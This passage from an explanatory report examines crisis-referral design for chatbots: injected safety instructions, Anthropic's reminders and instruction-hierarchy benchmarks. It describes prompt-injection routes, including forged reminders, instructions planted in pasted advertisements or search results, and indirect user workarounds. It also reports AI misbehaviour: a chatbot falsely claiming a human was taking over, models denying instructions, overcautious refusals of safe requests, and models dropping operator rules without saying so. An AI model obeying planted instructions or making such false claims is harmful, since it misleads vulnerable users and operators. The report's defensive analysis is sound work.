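The trials' results may differ because they measured different things. The Dutch team counted clicks straight after the message, while Koko asked about the hours that followed. The questions put to participants may also explain the difference. On Koko, only the treatment group had to say how likely they were to seek help and what was stopping them, whereas both groups did in the Dutch trial. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledged that the question about likelihood might have had its own effect, and they found no link between how many reasons a person explored and whether that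 person used help. If answering the questions makes people more likely to seek help, the Dutch control group benefited too. Over a third of the controls who finished clicked through, far more than the usual share of test-takers who visit the contact page, though they had volunteered for a study and had to choose a button to leave.

This suggests that the script for the user with the cover letter should ask a question. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study proposed asking whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or a crisis text line. Koko users who named the service they had tried chose the text line about three times as often as the suicide hotline. Someone who gave up on hold last month might well choose the text line too.

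### Why ratings and delivery counts mislead

The two trials also show why teams should measure whether people act on a message separately from whether they like it. On Koko, the added text raised reported use of help, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the bot, with about three-quarters of people calling the experience good. On the Dutch site, satisfaction rose but clicks did not.

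A person's first reaction to a referral also does not reliably predict what they will do. In Koko's treatment group, 43.3% of people who said they were not likely to use the services later reported using one, compared with 69.0% of those who said "very likely". A script can therefore work even when it irritates someone, as it eventually did for the man who wished he had listened sooner.

Delivery is no better as evidence. A log can show that a safety layer displayed a phone number 10,000 times, but the number of people it helped depends on a comparison:

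$$\text{effect} = P(\text{use of help} \mid \text{message}) - P(\text{use of help} \mid \text{no message})$$

Some people would have sought help without the safety message, and others won't seek it even with one. Tang and colleagues note that California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis lines and to report on how they do so. An operator could comply fully without knowing how many users fall into either group.

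*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One wrote that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", grew frustrated, and went to sleep. Yet 60% of respondents took another constructive step, which a study counting only helpline calls would have missed. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%).

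This sample can't give a reliable rate of helpline use. The respondents were volunteers, most were satisfied with their chatbot, and over half had never tried a helpline. Only four described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to the chatbot. Even if all 53 had been a random sample and had seen a referral, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, and even 5% of them would be 60,000.

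OpenAI's estimate counts people who disclose, but not how many of them saw a helpline number, clicked on it or called. Ajmani and colleagues couldn't measure this either, because they relied on people's memories and chose not to ask for transcripts. There is also little independent evidence. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible suicide prevention, only three of which tested messages sent to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk.

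Operators are well placed to collect better data. Koko ran its trial with a tool it normally used to compare design features such as colour palettes. A chatbot company could use the same kind of tool to randomly assign users to different crisis scripts, all with a working number so that no user goes without a referral. It could then compare how many people click through, how many keep talking, and how many later say they reached someone.

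## Steering the model with injected instructions

An operator who injects an instruction has to decide where it goes, how long the model keeps receiving it, and what it says. These choices affect the reply to the user with the cover letter and can cause problems several messages later.

### Where the instruction goes

The simplest place for an injected instruction is the system message at the start of the conversation. The operator can put crisis guidance there before the conversation begins, so it doesn't depend on a trigger. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing prompt for one of its models, tells Claude to put the wellbeing of a person in crisis ahead of the task they asked for. A safety layer could also edit the system message after the trigger fires, but in the running example about sixty messages would then separate the new text from the reply it is meant to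 change. Editing the start of the input also makes the server reprocess the whole conversation, which takes time.

A model may follow an instruction less closely when the instruction is far from the reply. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation for a tool that adds instructions while a model works, describes "instruction fade", in which a model gradually stops following its initial guidance after many turns. To address this, the tool repeats the guidance at the end of the input, just before the model writes.

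A system message in the middle of the conversation steers the model with the operator's authority. Anthropic introduced these messages with Claude Opus 4.8. In an ordinary chat, the message has to come directly after the user's turn, so it is the last thing the model reads before replying. When two system messages conflict, the later one takes precedence. If the operator's original prompt told the model to discuss only job applications, a crisis instruction added at message sixty-one would override that restriction.

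Two of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, are an exception. Anthropic warns that if one of them responds to the disclosure by searching for local crisis services, it may ignore an instruction that the safety layer adds after the search results. Their training to resist attackers makes them less likely to follow any instructions that arrive with a tool's output, which can include the operator's.

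The safety layer can also attach the instruction to the user's message, inside tags that mark it as a system notice. This works with almost any model because it needs no special message type. But only the tags indicate that the user didn't write the instruction, and users can type tags too.

Finally, where the provider allows prefilling, the safety layer can write the start of the reply. If it supplies "I'm really worried about you. You can call or text 988 right now", those words are certain to appear, as they would in a script, and the model can still make the rest of the reply personal. But the opening has to suit whatever the user wrote, and it includes no instructions for the rest of the reply, so the model could continue with an unsuitable response, such as a revised cover letter.

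### How long it stays

An injected instruction can apply to a single request or to every later one. Pydantic's tool offers both, and Pydantic recommends single-request instructions for advice about the next step and lasting ones for anything the model must still act on several steps later. Lasting reminders accumulate in the history, so if the tool adds one every ten requests, a run of 100 requests ends with ten copies.

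In a crisis, neither a one-reply instruction nor a lasting one is clearly right. A one-reply instruction is gone when the user answers "I already called them", and a trigger that checks only the latest message may not fire again. The model would then write its second reply, which may matter more than the first, without added guidance. A lasting instruction covers that reply, but it also applies if the user returns to the conversation two days later to ask about a comma, when a paragraph about helplines would be out of place.

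The operator can solve this by treating the crisis as a mode with a beginning and an end. Anthropic describes this pattern for a different purpose, giving a model standing permission to use an expensive tool. The application announces the mode, repeats a short reminder every several turns, and sends a notice when the mode ends. A safety layer could do the same after a disclosure, for example by keeping the guidance in force for the next ten messages whether or not the trigger fires again. It should end the mode with a new message rather than delete the original instructions, because deletion would leave the model's crisis replies in the history with nothing to explain them.

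### What it says

Operators often write safety guidance as a statement of values. For the user with the cover letter, a weak instruction might be:

> The user may be in distress. Please be supportive and put safety first.

A model could follow this and still produce four paragraphs of sympathy with no phone number. It could also refuse to continue, on the grounds that refusing is safest. A better instruction describes the reply:

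> A classifier has flagged the user's latest message as a possible statement of suicidal intent. The classifier is sometimes wrong, so if the message is clearly fiction or a quotation, continue as usual. If the user does seem to be at risk, leave their other task for now. Reply in under 120 words, in the same tone as before. Say that you are worried about them and, near the start, tell them they can call or text 988. If they have had trouble with a helpline, acknowledge it and suggest another way to reach one, without predicting that the next attempt will fail too. Ask one question, about whether someone they have mentioned could be with them now. Do not name or describe any method. Do not promise confidentiality or say whether a helpline would involve the police. You cannot contact anyone or pass this conversation to a person, so do not offer to.

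The operator can write all of this in advance, without knowing about the sister or the call that ended on hold. The model finds those details in the conversation, which a template can't do.

Several of the lines follow Anthropic's guidance to Claude. The Opus 5 prompt rules out naming methods, even when advising someone on what to remove from their home, and asking questions that assess how much danger the person is in. The question about company avoids that kind of assessment. The line about helplines that went badly comes from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which has Claude acknowledge a bad experience with crisis services without suggesting that the next one will go the same way. Both prompts forbid categorical claims about confidentiality or whether the authorities will get involved, because these vary with the circumstances. A model asked only to reassure the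 user could easily turn Koko's figure on how rarely lifelines send emergency services into "they won't call the police".

The longer instruction gives the model more requirements to miss, and its 120-word limit leaves little room for a user who wants to talk. It is an illustration and has no test results to support it. But a reviewer can check a reply against it line by line, which is impossible with "put safety first".

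### Anthropic's reminders

Anthropic has used injected instructions on its own site and describes them to Claude in its published prompts. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder or warning when a classifier fires or "another condition is met". The prompt lists six: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an IP (intellectual property) reminder and a long conversation reminder. Anthropic appends the long conversation reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions as a conversation grows.

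The same passage warns Claude about tagged text in the user's turn, because users can add it to the end of their own messages and claim that it comes from Anthropic. Claude can't check who wrote the text, so Anthropic gives it a rule based on content: a real reminder will never reduce Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values. Under this rule, any tagged text that claims to loosen the restrictions is forged, but text that asks for more care could be real, and following it usually does little harm.

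Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't use a reminder to tell Claude that a user is a crisis counsellor who needs franker answers, because Claude would have to treat the message as fake. To grant permissions, an operator needs a channel that users can't write to, such as a system message.

The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 still contained the passage, with the same six names as in the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September. That is good evidence that Anthropic keeps the system available, but it doesn't show how often each reminder is sent. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes only one version of the main prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so a company using it to build its own chatbot has to write its own guidance.

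None of the six names refers to suicide. For a disclosure like the one in the example, the published parts of Anthropic's approach are the standing guidance and the helpline banner.

Anthropic's prompts name the reminders but don't include their text. *Injection Attempts*, a page based on leaked prompts, prints what it presents as the wording of five of them. These texts may be out of date or inaccurate, so they are useful mainly as examples of how such instructions can be worded. In the leaked ethics reminder, Claude learns that a classifier flagged the message, that the message might be harmless, and that Claude can "proceed as normal" if so. The leaked cyber warning has no such exception, and requires Claude to decline to provide the code even if the request seems educational and the user insists.

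The ethics reminder seems more sensible when most flags are false alarms. But it depends on whether the model can tell false alarms from real ones, and on the reminder not making the model worse at this.

### Caution and judgement

An instruction can raise a model's hit rate, the share of dangerous messages it responds to, either by helping it recognise them better or by making it more cautious about everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people make decisions under uncertainty.

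The method starts from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. In this study, a hit was a refusal of an unsafe request and a false alarm was a refusal of a safe one. Two formulas combine the rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two rates on this scale. When d′ is 0, the system refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often. A lower criterion, c, means the system refuses more readily.

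The trigger from the first section has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 7%, so its d′ is 1.28 + 1.48 = 2.76 and its c is 0.10. In the model behind these formulas, lowering the threshold reduces c but does not change d′.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- rely on evidence
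- follow higher-ranking instructions first
- treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
- give limited, safe help
- analyse or transform a text without obeying it

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only named the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding". An explicit prompt also described when the priority applied, and the clearest level added what to do in uncertain cases. The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt. Ten of the models had freely available weights. In the refusal analysis, these ten received 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe.

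The other three were the frontier models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, each received only 28 to 30 requests. All the models received a shared set of 28 requests, 20 safe and 8 unsafe, so changing one answer to an unsafe request moves the hit rate for a given prompt by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini had the highest d′ of all 13 models, at 4.08, but with so few requests this is weak evidence that it is the best at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

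Prompt family affected caution much more than discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effects with partial η², the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors. Prompt family had a partial η² of .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability (d′). The criterion averaged 0.553 under prompts to answer and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it was higher under prompts to answer in all 13 models. The differences in d′ were small and varied from model to model. Prompts to answer had the highest average d′, 2.46, and prompts to rely on evidence averaged 2.25.

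Clearer wording also increased caution. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with those that covered uncertain cases, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The models became more willing to refuse even though many of the clearest prompts told them to answer requests that were clearly safe. An instruction such as "if the message is clearly fiction, continue as usual" may therefore help novelists less than intended.

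The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt, with a partial η² of .914 for its effect on discriminability. An operator whose model often mistakes harmless messages for dangerous ones will probably gain more from switching models than from rewriting the instruction.

With a d′ of about 2.37, moving from the average criterion for prompts to answer to the average for prompts to refuse works out to a rise in the hit rate from 74% to 81% and in the false alarm rate from 4.1% to 6.9%. If crisis instructions work in a similar way, this is a good reason to wait for a trigger before adding them. Among 100,000 conversations of which 100 are dangerous, a standing instruction with this effect would produce about 8 more correct responses and 2,700 more mistaken ones. If the safety layer added it only after the earlier trigger fired, the increases would be about 7 and 190. The second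 estimate assumes that the model and the trigger make their mistakes independently. In practice they will often make mistakes on the same messages, so the benefit of waiting is probably smaller.

Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted 2.4 million responses by what the model did. All six behaviours became more common under the prompts that asked for them:

| Behaviour | With prompts that ask for it | With all other prompts |
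|---|---|---|
| Answering the request | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Asking for clarification | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Refusing | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Citing higher-ranking instructions | 9.12% | 1.32% |
| Limited, safe help | 6.75% | 2.77% |
| Treating outside text as data | 0.96% | 0.23% |

These percentages show how much a model's behavior can still vary under a given prompt. Even when prompted to ask for clarification, the models did something else more than half the time. The percentages aren't adherence rates, though, since many of the requests gave the model no reason to behave as the prompt described.

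The labels are uncertain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned them without seeing the request. When one person checked 105 responses from the frontier models, the labels matched that person's judgment in 68.6% of cases, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. That category matters most in a crisis, where refusing is rarely the right response. The main analysis also counts safe help with an unsafe request as a miss, so a model could look worse at discriminating when it was being more useful.

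The study used system prompts at the start of a conversation and tested one safety priority at a time, so it is indirect evidence about an instruction that arrives after sixty messages. The main result seems fairly robust, though, because prompt family still had the larger effect on the criterion when the researchers used only the 10 models with full data (.360 against .063) and when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests (.215 against .060).

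Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its own site's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with no system prompt. Either better discrimination or a lower criterion would produce this improvement, and only a comparison that also includes harmless requests can distinguish between them.

### Guidance that doesn't fit

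A model that is more cautious in every conversation will apply some guidance where it doesn't belong. Anthropic's long conversation reminder probably has this effect, because it is triggered by length, which isn't a sign of danger. Someone who has spent three hours editing a novel can trigger it as easily as someone losing touch with reality. The leaked version contains instructions to avoid flattery and emojis, evaluate ideas critically, and raise concerns if Claude notices possible mental health symptoms.

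Claude users have complained about these reminders, and the leaked wording suggests how they could go wrong. After an hour of playful exchange, a writer would find that the model had suddenly stopped using emojis and replaced its praise with criticism. The line about symptoms also introduces mental illness into every conversation that reaches the required length. If the model then becomes more likely to treat enthusiasm as a symptom, it will do so mostly with people who are well, because most people in long conversations are well.

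Anthropic's published prompts partly address this problem by instructing Claude to follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on normally. The Opus 5 prompt adds that a reasonable disagreement with Claude isn't a sign of detachment from reality. These lines rely on the model's judgement of relevance, which Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts do little to improve.

A narrower condition would probably help more. An operator could send the style advice in every long conversation, but send the line about symptoms only when a classifier has found some sign of them. Instructions sent after a disclosure would probably benefit from a narrower condition too. An instruction to leave the user's other task for now is right for the first reply, but if it stays in force for days, the model will keep refusing to help with a job application that the user may badly need.

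### Reminders attributed to the user, or denied

A reminder in the user's turn is separated from the user's own words only by its tags. If the model mistakes the reminder for something the user wrote, it may reply "Thanks for letting me know about the safety guidelines" to someone who never mentioned any. The mistake could be worse in the running example, where the model might respond to a note saying "the user may be suicidal and should not be left alone" with "You said you shouldn't be left alone", attributing to the user a thought they hadn't expressed.

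This can also happen through ordinary software faults. One of Pydantic's reminders uses a second model to write the text. The tool puts that text in the user's channel and adds a system note identifying it as generated. In some set-ups, the conversation history passes through the user's browser between turns and the system note is lost. Pydantic warns that the reminder then reads as plain user text, and that software that shortens long histories may preserve it as something the user said. Keeping the history on the operator's server avoids the problem.

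The model can also make the opposite error and deny that it received an instruction. Suppose the safety layer adds an instruction for one reply only, and the user notices the change of tone and asks, "Did someone tell you to say that?" Anthropic explains that once such an instruction has lapsed, it stays in the stored conversation but the model no longer receives its text. The model might falsely answer that nobody told it anything, and nothing in its input would contradict that answer. A user who has just disclosed suicidal intent and suspects that someone is watching would have good reason to stop trusting the chatbot.

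Secrecy makes this more likely. The leaked ethics reminder instructs Claude not to mention the reminder, since the user can't see it, and *Risk and Refusal* likewise instructed its models not to mention the screening. The motive is reasonable, because a reply that opens with "A classifier has flagged you" would be alarming. But an instruction not to bring something up differs from an instruction to deny it. The operator can add a line to the permanent system message, where it will remain after the reminder has lapsed, saying that the service sometimes adds safety guidance and that the model should confirm this if the user asks.

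### Forged reminders

Third parties can also forge reminders. The user with the cover letter may have pasted in a job advertisement whose author included a line disguised as a system notice. Because real reminders never relax restrictions, the chatbot can recognize a notice that lifts the safety rules as a forgery. That rule doesn't help it detect a forgery that calls for extra caution, such as a false notice that the user is in crisis and must receive no further help with job applications. This does less harm than relaxing the rules, but it can still make the chatbot useless.

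Operators can also create an opening for forgeries if their safety layer quotes the user in a system message, as in "The user has just written: …", to show the model what the instruction refers to. Any commands in the quotation then gain the operator's authority. Pydantic's tool avoids this in one of its reminders by referring to the user's first request without repeating it. The well-specified instruction above does the same when it refers to "the user's latest message".

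If the safety layer has to include text that it didn't write, it can neutralize any tags in that text. Pydantic's tool replaces the characters that open a tag with harmless equivalents, so generated text can't close its own section and start a new one that appears to come from the system. The model can still be persuaded by what the text says.

### Promises the product can't keep

CNN reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT had falsely told Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide that year, that a human was taking over the conversation. This kind of error is particularly dangerous because someone who expects a trained person to take over may put off calling a helpline or waking a relative.

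An injected instruction can make this kind of error more likely. "Direct the user to human help" is sound advice, but a model may follow it by writing "I'm connecting you with someone now", as a counsellor or customer service agent might. The model has no information about what the surrounding product can do unless the operator describes it. Asking the model to be reassuring adds to the risk, since the most reassuring reply may be untrue.

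Scripts can also contain false promises if someone copies the wording from a service that does have staff on call. A reviewer who knows the product can fix the script once for every user. With generated replies, the operator has to state the product's limits in the instruction, as the last line of the longer example does, and then check what the model writes. An output check can search for phrases about connecting, transferring, alerting or staying on the line because they are distinctive enough.

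Where a product can transfer a conversation to a person, the application should announce the transfer once that person has accepted it. If the model announces it instead, the queue may be full or the counsellors may have gone home, leaving nobody to take over.

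## When the user's request conflicts with the injected instruction

A clear instruction in the right place can still fail if the user asks for the opposite. Suppose the injected instruction produces a good first reply to the user with the cover letter, one that gives the 988 number near the start. The user answers, "Please stop giving me numbers. Just talk to me." The instruction still requires the number, and under the instruction hierarchy, the model should follow the operator's instruction. Whether it does depends on how the developer trained the model, how the operator worded the instruction, and what the user asks for.

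### How models learn to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that language models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from a user or a web page. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search.

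"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations with instructions at several levels of priority. To make examples with compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. The model learned to follow all the parts. When instructions conflicted, it mostly learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one, and to refuse if that left it no way to proceed. After training, its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

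OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked developers above users. OpenAI now uses four levels, which *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) lists as system, developer, user and tool. The system message comes from the model's provider and outranks the developer's, which comes from the company that built the chatbot. Anthropic likewise ranks operators above users.

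Guo and colleagues express the rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Starting from the top of the ranking, let B<sub>i−1</sub> be the replies that satisfy the instructions so far, and C<sub>i</sub> the replies that the next role would accept. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the operator accepts only replies that contain the number. If the user asks for shorter sentences, the model can satisfy both the operator and the user, and should do so. If the user asks for no numbers, no reply satisfies both, so the rule keeps the set of replies the operator accepts. Read literally, the rule then discards everything else the user asked for, including the request to talk, because C<sub>i</sub> covers all of a role's instructions together. In explaining the formula, though, Guo and colleagues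 have the model ignore only the instructions that conflict.

### Why the ranking can fail

A database rejects a command from an account without permission, however the command is worded, but a language model has no equivalent check. The labels that mark a message as the operator's or the user's are part of the same input as the messages, and training only makes some replies more likely than others when those labels are present. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis that models lack any mechanism for enforcing priority between sources.

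The user's request, "Please stop giving me numbers," makes the model less likely to include a number in its reply. The injected instruction makes it more likely to include one, but nothing in the software guarantees that the instruction will have the larger effect.

*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that makes the operator's instructions easier for a model to tell apart from the user's. It gives instructions at each level their own embedding, the numerical form in which a model receives text. The model still has to learn which instructions to follow.

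Training also tends to treat every violation alike. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* states that no method published before its own made the training penalty depend on how serious the violation was. Without such weighting, training gives a model no more reason to keep a crisis number in its reply than to keep a word the operator likes.

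### The tests of 2025

*IHEval* (2025) tested models on nine tasks that a program could score, each with a version where the instructions agreed and one where they conflicted. It found that mainstream models had difficulty recognising which instruction had priority.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) introduced a more realistic test called RealGuardrails. It uses 14 system prompts adapted from chatbots published on OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar site, HuggingChat. In 239 handwritten cases, the user either stays within the chatbot's rules or asks it to break them. Another 504 cases include examples of unrelated tasks to test whether they distract the model from its system prompt. A user who spends an evening working on a cover letter with a model could unintentionally distract it in a similar way. Guo and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, which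 scored 82% on the handwritten cases and 88% on the distracting ones.

The results in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) were much worse. The researchers combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules. In one example, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the two rules swapped, to separate obedience to the system message from a general preference for, say, longer answers.

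With only one rule to follow, the six models obeyed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the average share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 9.6% for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised this share for most models, but the highest result with that line was 63.8%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. Larger models were not reliably better at following the system message.

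A reply that satisfied neither rule, such as one that mixed capitals with lowercase, also counted as a failure, so the failure rate isn't the rate at which the model followed the user's instruction. Many people would also think a chatbot should let the user decide how long a blog post is. The results are still useful to an operator because models rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o did so in 12% of replies and the Qwen model in 0.1%. If a model drops the helpline number at the user's request, it probably won't say so, and the operator will find out only by checking the reply.

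### Results by model and type of rule

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of conflicts. In 499 of its scenarios, the system message sets a rule and the user makes a single request that conflicts with it. The study ran 32 model configurations five times each, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. The average configuration kept the rule in 84.6% of these conflicts. When the request was compatible with the rule, it passed 96.6% of the checks, so most of the failures come from the conflict.

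The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which selected models followed the rule. The last three columns use a smaller, matched set of scenarios to compare results when the system message states the rule more or less firmly.

| Model | All rules | Accurate, complete information | Topic and stance | Rule stated plainly | With firmer wording | With a scripted refusal too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
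| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 75.8 | 96.7 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 87.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 93.8 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

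Both this benchmark and Control Illusion tested GPT-4o. It followed the system message in 40.8% of Geng and colleagues' conflicts but followed 79.9% of McCauley and colleagues' format rules. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but much of the apparent progress between the studies probably comes from the change of test. Some of the progress is real, since newer models did better on the same format rules, with GPT-5.4 scoring 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 91.6%. The best models can now prioritize simple instructions fairly reliably, though the benchmark doesn't include their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Small, cheap models may still often fail to follow the system message. GLM 4.7 Flash followed only 39.2% of the format rules.

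The type of rule also matters. Models averaged 97.1% on staying within a permitted topic, but only 68.7% when the system message required them to include certain details from a record and the user's request conflicted with that. A crisis instruction contains both types of rule. "Leave the other task for now" restricts the topic, while "tell them they can call or text 988" requires a particular detail. If the benchmark results apply here, a user will find it easier to get the model to omit the number than to get it to resume work on the cover letter.

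Firmer wording raised the average pass rate from 78.3% to 93.2%. It ruled out workarounds, such as encoding a forbidden word, and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Adding a refusal for the model to recite lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A pass now required both keeping the rule and giving the prescribed refusal, so some failed replies may have kept the rule without using that refusal. An operator who needs exact wording shouldn't count on a model to reproduce it.

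Users can get around a rule without openly challenging it. In one scenario, the rule forbids the word "example", and the user asks what "e.g." means. Models followed the rule slightly less often with indirect requests like this (83.1%) than with direct ones (85.8%). For Grok 4.20 with reasoning on, the rate was 86.3% with indirect requests and 96.3% with direct ones. The user with the cover letter might write, "Can we go back to how we were talking an hour ago?" That request doesn't mention helplines, but a model that returns to its earlier style may well leave them out.

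### Conflicting text from documents

In a separate set of 1,824 scenarios, the conflicting instruction appeared in text that a tool returned, such as an email, a web page or a product description. Attackers use this route because they can plant text where a model will later read it. Models resisted these instructions in 69.6% of cases on average, ranging from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that did well against users didn't necessarily do well here. Grok 4.20 with reasoning kept 92.7% of the rules when the user challenged them but resisted only 61.2% of the planted instructions.

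A detailed warning in the system message about untrusted text raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. If a crisis reply depends on a search for local services, the operator needs to test the chosen model with text from search results as well as with user messages.

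### Users who claim authority

A user can also push back by claiming expertise, as in "I'm a psychiatric nurse, I know all about these numbers." Under the instruction hierarchy, this claim has no special status because it arrives in a user message. But models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to rank and expertise, so the claim might influence them anyway.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes tests by Geng and colleagues that attribute conflicting instructions to sources of different status: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of surveyed experts and a minority. Each test puts both instructions in a single user message. The tests can therefore measure whether a model favours the higher-status source, but they can't show that a user who claims high status would overrule a real system message.

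*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that credentials alone have little effect on whether a model defers. Describing the model's partner as an expert with a doctorate and 18 years of experience produced a gap of only 6%, which could easily be chance. Telling the model that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgement significant weight had more effect. If this applies to chatbots, a user who says "I'm a nurse" is less likely to displace a crisis instruction than one who says "treat my judgement as final". The second statement is itself an instruction, so the model again faces an ordinary conflict between user and operator.

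### What further training adds

Guo and colleagues tried to improve how GPT-5-Mini handles conflicts by training it on tasks such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. They kept the tasks easy so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. A second model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it to make it more effective. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's answer followed the original rule.

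A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing everything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential, and counted refusing them as a failure.

Across 16 tests, the average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On conflicts between developer and user, the cases most like a user resisting an injected instruction, it rose from 83% to 95%. RealGuardrails scores rose by seven points on both sets of cases. When people attacked the model and adapted to its answers, the attacks failed 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%.

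In the test that most resembles a crisis instruction, the system prompt contained a safety policy. Training cut the model's unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained helpful. Its score on a separate test for needless refusals barely changed, from 91% to 90%. This is evidence that the model was not simply refusing more often, whereas more refusals were the main effect Gupta and Tanwisuth found when they changed system prompts.

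Training did not improve the score on conflicts between system and developer instructions, which stayed at 86%. This could matter if a model provider adds a crisis instruction at the system level to a chatbot whose developer told it to discuss only job applications. The trained model's score on a measure of whether people like its style also fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40. That drop could matter more to someone in distress than to someone asking about a spreadsheet.

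Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish a goal, which is what the model should accomplish, from a constraint, which limits how it does so. "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. They found that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

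The researchers generated 9,544 conflicts between goals. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the capital and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. A program can carry out each instruction, so it can produce the right and wrong answers without anyone judging them. The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the right answers.

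They measured the result with a ratio:

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{\text{performance with a conflict}}{\text{performance without one}}$$

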